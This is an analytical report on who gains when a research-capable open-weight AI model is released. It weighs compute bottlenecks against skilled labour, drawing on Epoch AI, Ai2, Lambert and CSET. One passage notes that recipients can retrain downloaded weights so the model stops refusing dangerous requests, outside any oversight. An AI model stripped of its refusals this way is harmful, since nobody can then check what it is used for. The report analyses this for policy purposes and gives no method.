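# Who gains when the weights of a research-capable AI model are released: compute bottlenecks and the recipients of open models

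## What AI research runs on, and what a downloaded model adds to it

An AI language model is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials that training turns until the model predicts text well. The weights then hold most of what the model has learned. American labs generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers, the leading ones now mostly Chinese, publish theirs so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Weights published this way are called open weights, and a recipient is any person, company, university or state that obtains them.

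Some models, including open ones, are also research-capable, meaning they can do a substantial part of AI research, such as proposing, coding, running and analysing experiments. One side of the dispute over releasing such models holds that a release mainly speeds up rival labs and states that already have large amounts of computing power ("compute"), because AI research needs compute for experiments and downloading a model doesn't provide any. The other side holds that a release also speeds up the many small groups with little compute, because a shortage of skilled labour was holding them back and much useful research takes little compute to test.

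The largest open models at present come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up. It unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. The model is a "mixture of experts" with 896 sub-networks, and it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through 16 of them. The summary also reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests AI research by having an AI agent improve a small model through further training. Kimi K3 scored 36.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 41.4.

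Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn, with news of its release dated 5 November in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has the same size and design but differs in its "substantially larger post-training compute", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Such open models lag the best closed models by several months on average, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

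### What a recipient can do with the weights

A customer of a paid service sends text to the supplier's machines and gets text back. The supplier can read the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without going through the supplier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), anyone can study, modify, share and use a model whose weights have been released, on their own computers or cloud accounts, and nobody can recall it.

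Modification means further training on data the recipient chooses. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes how the display maker BOE built a model for its factories on top of Chinese open models. A lab could do the same with records of its own experiments. Some paid services also allow limited retraining, but on the supplier's terms. A recipient who has the weights is not bound by those terms, and can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

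Running a model unmonitored matters more for some kinds of research than for others. When Moonshot tested rival models on 80 of its own coding tasks, which include cybersecurity and safety work, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. A downloaded model can also refuse, but the recipient can modify it so that it doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the original developer has no oversight of what happens after that.

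Released weights also remain available even if the developer restricts access to its own service. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko reports. By the day the weights were released, seven providers were selling access to the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, according to Willison. A recipient without suitable hardware can rent from one of these hosts and move to another if the first cuts it off, though it gives up some privacy. Under the licence, a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, but nothing technical enforces this, so it binds only companies that care about being sued.

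An open-weight model isn't necessarily fully open source, because a developer can publish the weights and withhold the training data, the training code and the record of what it tried.

### The inputs to AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work at a leading lab between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments. All of this is cognitive labour, whether a person or a model does it. The table lists it alongside the other resources that research uses.

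| Input | What it is | What a download supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labour | The thinking and coding that goes into research | A large supply, up to the limit of the model's ability |
| Inference compute | Computing power for running a finished model, including one that works as a researcher | None |
| Experiment compute | Computing power for trial runs that test research ideas | None |
| Training compute | Computing power for the final run that produces a model | None for a new model, but the recipient need not repeat the run behind the downloaded one |
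| Data | Text, practice tasks and worked answers to train on | Whatever the model can write; the developer's own training data usually stays private |
| Know-how | Knowledge of which methods work and how to make them run | Some: the design is visible, and a technical report may explain more |

Two of these entries need qualification. Generating data with a model uses inference compute, sometimes a great deal of it. Labs also share know-how unevenly. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, praises the thoroughness of Chinese labs' technical reports but finds no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which is the step that separates Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3.

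So a download mostly adds cognitive labour, which is idle until somebody pays to run the model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, around the clock, for as long as compute is available. A group with a fixed number of chips therefore has to divide them between running the AI researcher and running its experiments, a choice it would not face with a human research team.

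A compute bottleneck is the point at which more cognitive labour adds little because there is too little compute to test its ideas. How soon a group reaches it depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input replaces another. Much of the dispute is about the value of this number. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more or better thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed brings smaller and smaller returns.

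### One idea, from proposal to large run

The history of Muon shows where the compute goes. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that converts a model's errors during training into small changes to its weights. For years the standard optimizer was AdamW. Muon adds a step that reshapes each block of changes so that they are about equally large in every direction. Its inventors proposed it in 2024 and tested it in small experiments on NanoGPT, a compact language-model setup popular with hobbyists and academics.

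Trials of this kind are repeated at increasing model sizes. *NorMuon* (2025), which proposes a refinement of Muon, includes tests at 124 million, 350 million, 1.1 billion and 5.4 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 15% to 35% of this in practice. At 25%, and with 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, a rough calculation shows that training the smallest model takes about two H100-hours (one H100-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100 chip) and training the largest takes about 3,900.

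A method that works at these sizes may still fail at larger ones. Moonshot then used Muon to train a larger model, Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens of text. By the same arithmetic, the training took around 115,000 H100-hours, or between $170,000 and $350,000 at the hourly prices Denain and Wu use. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that, to make the method work at this scale, Moonshot's researchers had to add weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and adjust the size of the updates.

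Even then the matter was open. *Dion* (2025) estimates how much time Muon would have added to the training of Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. Muon's extra calculation would take about 24 seconds per training step for one class of weights, adding 278 days over about a million steps. Muon's inventors had put the overhead at 0.5%. The estimates differ largely because of how the work was spread over thousands of chips. In theory the extra calculation could be shared out better, but nobody had yet shown this working. On the assumptions above, a full run the size of Llama 3 405B would need roughly 43 million H100-hours, some 370 times as many as the Moonlight test.

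SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) reports that Moonshot used Muon anyway, to speed up training of the trillion-parameter base model under Kimi K2.5. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites the finding that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW.

Coming up with the idea took almost no compute. Nearly all the compute went into testing whether it could be trusted. The total is also larger than one success story suggests, because ideas that failed in smaller tests used compute too. The tests that use the most compute are near-frontier experiments, trial runs close in size to the largest current training runs. They matter most for scale-dependent improvements, which are changes in method whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. A small trial can make such a change look hardly worth having. Epoch AI's *Keeping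 up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of a scale-dependent improvement.

### How much of the compute goes on finding out

The best measurement comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models with unusually full records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time behind Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Of the 8.34 million H100-hours used, final runs took 1.49 million. The other 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to development: failed runs, searches for good settings, comparisons of data mixtures, and tests that remove one component to see what it contributed. Development's share was lowest in pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, at 68.5%, because the final run there is so big. The share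 was 97.5% in data mixing and the mid-training stage that follows, and 91% to 93% in reinforcement learning. An earlier Ai2 count, for a simpler process, found about 50%.

Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate from company finances that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. They estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose their compute spending. The remaining 77% to 90% went to other research and development compute. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, combines the two studies and puts this remainder at about 80%, "with meaningful error bars".

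The evidence for these shares is limited. Olmo 3 is far smaller than a leading model, and the financial estimates cover three companies and go no later than 2025. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, the share for final runs drops from 22.6% to about 12%. The studies also count different things. Ai2's 82.2% excludes 4.9 million chip-hours used to generate training data on a different make of chip, while Denain and Wu's 77% to 90% includes data generation and models that the companies trained but never released. Experiment compute is therefore a large part of the 80% but not all of it.

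Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, between jobs or after a crash. An idle chip costs money but performs no operations, so development's share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat below 80%. Denain and Wu recognise that counting arithmetic operations instead of hours or dollars should lower development's share, whereas Morrison and colleagues conclude that it would raise it.

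None of this changes the broad picture, in which most of the compute behind a model goes to working out how to build it. The implications for recipients of open models are less clear. If exploration is the main expense, labs with the compute to explore have a large advantage. But a follower who can see what worked may skip much of the exploration, and Lambert argues that Chinese labs save money this way by reading each other's reports. Followers who save on experiments should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax seems to do so, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

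### Absolute and relative gains

A recipient can gain from a release in absolute terms, by getting more research done than it would have without the weights, or in relative terms, by improving its position compared with everyone else's. Who gains from a given release can depend on which kind of gain is being measured.

In this report, a compute-rich group has about as much compute as the leading labs, and a compute-poor group has a tenth of that or less. For example, Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To use invented numbers, suppose a compute-rich lab makes 100 units of research progress a year and a compute-poor group makes 10. If a release speeds both up by 30%, they make 130 and 13. The lab gains ten times as many units, and the ratio between them stays at ten to one. If the release instead speeds up the lab by 10%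 and the group by 50%, they make 110 and 15. The lab still gains more units, but the ratio falls to about seven to one. If the lab already has a better model of its own and gets nothing from the download, only the group gains, both in units and relative to the other.

Whether relative or absolute gains matter depends on the outcome one fears or hopes for. In a race between leading labs or states, relative position matters, so a release that helps everyone equally changes little. Absolute gains matter when a group needs a fixed amount of progress, such as enough to build a particular dangerous capability or finish a useful piece of safety research. A group that needs 12 units of progress succeeds if it reaches 13, even if the lab has meanwhile gone from 100 to 130.

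## The case that released weights mainly help those who already hold compute

Proponents of this view accept that a small group could get more research done with a good open model than without one, but they think a recipient with many chips would gain so much more that the small group's relative position would stay the same or get worse. Most of their arguments come from a wider debate about how far AI can speed up AI research, so the implications for open weights have to be worked out.

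### Paying for compute twice

Copies of a released model and the experiments they design run on the same chips, so a recipient with more chips can run more of both. Suppose one recipient has 10,000 chips, another has 100, and each uses a fifth of them to run the model. The first has 2,000 chips for the model and 8,000 for experiments, while the second has 20 and 80. The number of human researchers doesn't scale with chips in this way. A university with 100 chips may well have 50 good researchers, but a lab with 10,000 chips is unlikely to have 5,000. Some groups with few chips therefore have many researchers per chip, and that advantage matters less once AI does the research.

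Some sceptics doubt that AI researchers would justify the chips they run on, even at a leading lab. The lab's chips are already busy around the clock, they argue, so running an AI researcher displaces some experiments, while a human engineer needs no chips to think. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk, a newsletter, describes research teams that receive a compute budget in advance and always queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. A new researcher then speeds up the work only by having better ideas than the average colleague, which the commenter doubts, without giving data, that AI will manage in the short term. If the commenter is right, leading labs may not gain much from a release, because their chips are already busy testing good human ideas. The biggest winner would be someone with plenty of chips and too few people who know what to do with them, such as a state with a new data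 centre.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the most valuable improvements in method take a lot of compute to find and check. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant roughly estimated how much the double need for compute matters. They guessed that cutting compute fivefold would make algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) about 2 times slower with a fixed staff of human researchers, and about 3.5 times slower with fully automated research.

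The commenter assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to the researchers' speed to the power 0.5 times compute to the power 0.5. Dividing compute by five then slows progress by a factor of 5 to the power 0.5, or about 2.2. When AI does the research, the cut also removes four-fifths of the researchers, because each one needs chips to run, but the rest are as fast and as able as before. Having ten times as many workers helps less than making them ten times as fast, so the commenter gives the number of workers a further exponent of 0.5, which makes 0.25 overall. The total slowdown is 5 to the power 0.75, or about 3.3. The commenter rounds this up to 3.5 because they expect experiments to matter more once research is automated and the compute shortage to slow the AI researchers a little as well.

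All these exponents are guesses. The commenter checked them against survey figures published with *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario. Those figures suggest a compute exponent of 0.43 and give nearly the same slowdowns. The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which is in dispute.

The estimate compares one group before and after a cut, but the same formula can compare two groups before and after a release. Suppose a small group has a tenth of a lab's compute, and both replace their human researchers with copies of the same released model, in proportion to their chips. The table shows how many times faster the lab would progress than the small group.

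| Small group's human staff | Lab's lead when people do the research | Lab's lead when the released model does it |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the lab | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| A tenth as many | 5.6 times | 5.6 times |
| A hundredth as many | 10 times | 5.6 times |

So the double need for compute widens the gap only for groups with more people per chip than the lab. A university department might be in that position. A start-up with three employees and some rented chips would move closer to the lab, which is a serious problem for applying the argument to small groups in general. The table describes a limiting case, since no model can yet replace a whole research staff. It also assumes that the lab had nothing as good before the release.

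Another reply is that labour matters a great deal even when compute stays fixed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, argues this by comparing imaginary companies that use the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and works for a year. SlowCorp has 800 less skilled ones and only a week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company with fully automated research, has the equivalent of 200,000 staff working for 50 years. The argument is that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly should expect AutomatedCorp to do very well.

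That doesn't quite follow, because either labour or compute can be the scarce input. SlowCorp could fail for lack of labour while AutomatedCorp runs out of useful experiments. Even if the argument is right about leading labs, a recipient of open weights would have to run its 200,000 AI staff on its own chips, so a group with little compute could use only a small part of the benefit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion about labour, finding a good chance that compute bottlenecks wouldn't slow AI-driven software progress until its late stages.

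### Can a shared advantage close a gap?

The second argument applies even if AI researchers turn out to need little compute to run. In its April 2026 essay on labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, Epoch AI points out that a new source of efficiency closes the gap only if it helps those labs much more than it helps the leaders. Epoch AI looks for ways those labs could catch up that meet this condition.

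One way compute-poor labs can compete is by inventing better methods, and they have some advantages in doing so. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, developed a cheaper form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to each other) and a widely used reinforcement learning method. Scarcity may also push such labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a leading lab has more to lose if an unproven method ruins a huge training run.

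The leading labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute, but still considers it significant that they came from compute-rich labs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those labs also had many of the best researchers, and releasing a research-capable model gives other labs the research ability that is scarce there.

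The other way is to copy. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from scraps of public information. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make others try. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's model used about half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for the original. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some with several times less training compute.

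Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The essay also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2% to 3% rise in a company's market value. That benefit is real, though market value is a poor measure of AI progress.

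Compute-rich labs can also copy from compute-poor ones, and this is the essay's most important point for open weights. They can read those labs' papers and hire their staff, and open models make those labs' methods easier to study. The Muon optimizer spread this way, from small experiments to Moonshot's trillion-parameter models. A leading lab with a better model may not need an open model to do its research, but it can still learn from the design and test the ideas at a scale the inventor lacks the compute to reach.

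Compute-poor labs can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which, according to a guess in the essay, narrows the gap several times over without closing it. The essay's overall conclusion, based on limited evidence, is that these labs probably can't make up a tenfold compute disadvantage. Leading companies can also, according to the essay, run more of the best AIs on their own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from this were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". If they grow, the capability gap could widen even while the compute gap stays the same.

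Epoch AI was writing about labs trying to reach the frontier, and applying its test to the release itself gives a different answer. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can handle, and cites Epoch AI's own average of about four months. By the time the weights come out, a leading closed lab has typically had a model of that standard for months and already has a better one. The release therefore helps the labs and groups behind it more, which is the kind of lopsided gain that Epoch AI says is needed.

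But the leading lab has also spent those months running many copies of its better model on its own research. Whether the gap narrows depends on how much those copies achieve. Epoch AI finds that the lag for open models has stayed roughly constant so far, even though the gap in training compute has widened somewhat.

### Erdil's doubts about fixed compute

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI researchers can produce enormous progress without more chips. In a November 2026 discussion published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he described a "software-only singularity", in which compute stays fixed and so, roughly, does data, apart from what AI generates. Better AIs use these resources more efficiently to produce still better AIs, until ten years of progress happen in about six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next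 three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put it above 50%.

If Erdil is right, someone with few chips who downloads a research-capable model probably won't set off runaway improvement. The model would make its owner more productive for a while, until the shortage of chips limited further gains. But a 10% to 20% chance of runaway improvement is not small, and a group can gain a lot from an open model without making anything like ten years of progress in six months.

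Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked at Epoch AI, explained the reasoning further in a 2025 interview with Patel. Besiroglu noted that new algorithms and model designs come mostly from labs with many chips, and seldom from academia or small institutes. Traditional software has become roughly 30% more efficient each year, about as fast as hardware has improved. In AI, software progress sped up in the deep learning era, just when training compute began to grow faster. Several of the best-known advances, including the Transformer, were ways of using more compute.

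Patel objected that two things rising together needn't mean that one causes the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that when inputs are complementary, having the most chips doesn't guarantee victory. A badly run lab can waste its compute and lose to a good team. Similarly, an army needs both leadership and soldiers, and excellent leadership won't take 100 soldiers very far. On this view, a release could still help a group whose main shortage is skill. For Erdil, the hard question is how far improvement can go before compute becomes the constraint.

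Patel also cited a survey in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. By Patel's account, they said about a third of their usual progress. That implies a compute exponent of about 0.32, so a fivefold cut would slow them by a factor of only 1.7. Erdil wasn't persuaded, because a single researcher who loses compute still benefits from the discoveries of others who have plenty. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has only a thirtieth of its compute.

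This point is fair about the industry as a whole, but it helps the other side in the dispute over open weights. Like the researcher in the survey, a small recipient has little compute in a field where others have a lot and publish some of what they find. The survey may therefore be a better guide to what a small group could do with a released model than to whether AI progress as a whole would explode. Its answers are still guesses, though, and people at well-equipped labs may misjudge what working with little compute would be like.

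The assumption that data is a fixed resource is also open to challenge. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text generation, which is work that machine learning researchers do and AI could take over. But generating text takes inference compute, and comparing filters requires training models on the filtered data, so the groups with the most chips could still improve their data fastest.

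### The recipients this view expects to gain

The clearest winner would be a rival lab with plenty of compute and a weaker model. Such labs exist. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and 4 were inefficient for their size, and guesses the same about the Chinese company ByteDance's Doubao Pro. A company in that position could immediately use a better open model for its own research, with enough chips left over to test the resulting ideas at a realistic size.

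Cloud companies gain a product to sell without having paid to train it. Krywko describes Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 as a way to benefit from other companies' computing power by letting them host a model that Moonshot lacks the capacity to serve. The hosts' gain is commercial, and it becomes a research gain only if they reserve some of their chips for running AI researchers or spend the income on research.

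For states, this view implies that the supply of chips matters more than access to weights. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights could therefore help a well-equipped American rival more than it helps most companies in China. A state that has bought chips but has few experienced researchers would also benefit, because the model would supply the research skill it lacks. Chip controls would only partly limit these gains, since companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud.

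In each case the recipient has a lot of compute but did not already have access to an equally good model. The companies with the most compute mostly have strong models of their own, so there may be few such recipients. If so, a release could make little difference to most organizations with a lot of compute and still matter a great deal to groups that had no comparable model to do research.

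## The case that released weights help many smaller groups

People who hold the opposing view expect a release to reach well beyond the groups with the most compute, because the groups that had no comparable model before it far outnumber the labs and states with large stocks of chips. Some welcome this spread. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, argues that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own. Others, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, fear the spread because nobody can supervise so many users.

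### A researcher for groups that can't hire one

Most universities and start-ups can't match the salaries that leading labs pay researchers. If a free model can do much of a researcher's work, it gives small groups the skilled labor that was hardest for them to get. A leading lab gains less because it already has good researchers and a better model of its own.

Some survey evidence suggests that skill was scarcer than compute. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked more than 500 AI researchers about their projects and found more concern about talent and data than about access to compute. But the answers date from June and July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to *Compute Survey 2022* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Researchers also tend to choose projects that fit the chips they have, so they may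 not have counted projects that a lack of compute had already ruled out.

More recent figures look worse for small groups. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100 GPUs, so most academics would have to rent access to it or settle for a smaller model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that smaller versions, which fit on ordinary servers, get poorer countries around part of the hardware barrier. Smaller models are usually worse at research, though.

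Four GPUs can support a lot of published work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers papers on natural language processing. Among those from 2025 that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median capacity was 1,248 trillion operations a second, the rated speed of four of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Only about half of the 2025 papers gave both the type and number of their GPUs, so these figures are incomplete. However, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that projects with more GPU power generally produce stronger models and have a better chance of publication at top venues. Both findings can be true, since compute should matter most for work on foundation models (large general-purpose ones).

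How much a group gains also depends on what it could have obtained without the release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for attackers and defenders who want a powerful AI model. A group's gain from immediate release is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the probability that the group would otherwise lack an adequate substitute at a chosen date. Under Commey's illustrative assumptions, well-equipped attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and scattered defenders after about 1.43. If the chosen date is one year after release, attackers gain 39% of the model's usefulness to them and defenders gain 50%. Groups with almost no other way to get such a model, including amateur attackers, gain nearly all of its usefulness.

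This favours small groups as long as the model is equally useful to everyone. For AI research it probably isn't, because a recipient with more chips can test more of the model's suggestions. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more (0.68 against 0.61), because the model is five times as useful to them. So someone who thinks compute is decisive can accept the formula and assume the model is useful enough to groups with more compute that they gain the most. Nobody has measured how many times more useful a model is to those groups for research.

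### What researchers have done with open weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET study, examines who has used open weights and for what. It covers eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviews up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 without duplicates). Many papers used models in more than one of the ways listed in this table.

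| Use of the weights | What it involves | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studying a model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, for example to handle longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Further training on large amounts of general text | 8% |
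| Combination | Merging models, or joining a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different chips | 1% |

The team also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. All but eight only sent the model text and studied its replies. Those eight used OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service, and the team had searched for them specifically. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that studying how a model works inside, as some safety research does, usually requires its weights.

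Some of the work was cheap and had a wide effect. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 to compute attention in a new way that was faster and needed less memory. Their paper has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the method. At Ohio State University, researchers fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. The chemistry model mainly helps chemists, while the faster attention method helps anyone who trains a language model and saves the most money for whoever trains the largest ones.

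Universities took part in 87% of the papers and companies in 50%, with 35% involving both. Miller and colleagues think the universities' share is large mainly because they publish more than companies do. About 65% of the papers had authors at American organizations and 38% at Chinese ones, followed by Britain and Canada with 6% each. The sample leans towards American models and research in English, which probably exaggerates the American share. Even so, it is much stronger evidence that open weights help universities than that they help poorer countries.

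The study also provides little evidence about models that do research. In the papers, people did the thinking, and the model was what they studied or improved. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and none could have carried out much research itself. The study shows that groups without the means to train a large model will use a free one in many ways, but not how much more they could do with a free model that can do research.

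### Sharing the cost of experiments

A small group doesn't have to run every experiment itself if other labs share their results. Lambert's May 2026 argument starts from the estimate that about 80% of a leading model's compute goes to development. Labs that skip tests a peer has already reported benefit from the combined compute of everyone who shares results, which could be far more than any one of them has.

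Lambert compares open models with open-source software, where users share the cost of the product by finding bugs and adding features. Users of an open model give its developer much less in return. The developer pays nearly the whole cost, and the savings appear later, when it and other labs build their next models.

To estimate roughly how much compute labs could save by sharing development, suppose five open labs have 100 units each, and each uses 80 on development and 20 on its final run. If they divided the development work perfectly, each would use 16 units for its share and 20 for its run, 36 in total. With more labs the total would fall further, but never below the 20 for the final run, so sharing development couldn't cut a lab's compute use more than fivefold. That isn't enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A group that downloads the finished weights avoids the final run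 too, which it couldn't do with technical reports alone.

The five labs could instead keep spending as before and pool what they learn, which would give them 400 units of development work to draw on. A closed lab with ten times the compute of any one of them would have 800 of its own, and could read about the 400 as well. Lambert concedes that closed labs benefit from open research, but argues that they often benefit less because they are some months ahead. This holds when open labs rediscover what a closed lab already knows, but a head start doesn't make a finding less useful to a closed lab that hasn't tried the idea.

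The sharing is also incomplete. Lambert describes companies that take open tools, improve them privately and let the public versions fall behind. He thinks this will have to become less common for the system to work. The labs also don't build on one common base model, because each fits its model to its own hardware and data.

Still, the best closed models haven't pulled further ahead of open ones, which Lambert (2026), in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, finds surprising given how much more compute their makers have. Shared experiments could be part of the explanation, and so could open labs training on closed models' outputs. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says that if such accusations hold, open models are largely free-riding on closed labs' spending. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, nonetheless calls open models a lifeline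 for academic research, including his own.

The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, an appeal from August 2025, puts more weight on the number of ideas people try. Closed labs can cover only some of the possible ideas and devote most of their resources to the next model. Outside researchers can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results, and they rely on open models to do so. For example, researchers have largely used Alibaba's open Qwen models to study reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. When the appeal came out, models derived from Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models added each month to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

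The same appeal calls for several American labs with at least 10,000 leading GPUs each, and warns that spreading the money over many small projects wouldn't produce leading models. Under this plan, small groups would do much of the research, using models that a few large organizations had paid for.

Those organizations may stop paying. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy, as Artzi notes. Lambert predicts that fewer and fewer companies will release models close to the frontier (*The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Interconnects, April 2026). He doubts that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep funding the rising costs, and expects companies that need open models to end up financing them jointly. Nvidia had seemed best placed to sponsor them in the meantime, but Lambert calls the resignation of its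 chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models (*Open-source AI without Jensen*, 2026). Without new releases, a group would keep any model it had already downloaded, but that model would fall further behind each month.

Several supporters accept that weights alone aren't enough. The signatories of the Microsoft letter ask governments to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a shared research institution with frontier-scale compute, but admits that even this institution couldn't match the budgets of the largest private labs. He hopes that having less compute would lead its researchers to new designs that the labs overlook.

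### Can cheaply trained models catch up?

The next argument would apply even if nobody released any weights. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns to training compute diminish so steeply that "meek" models, trained on small budgets, will approach the best ones. They judge a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text, and use a published scaling law:

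loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in arithmetic operations. No amount of compute can get below the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the part above 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

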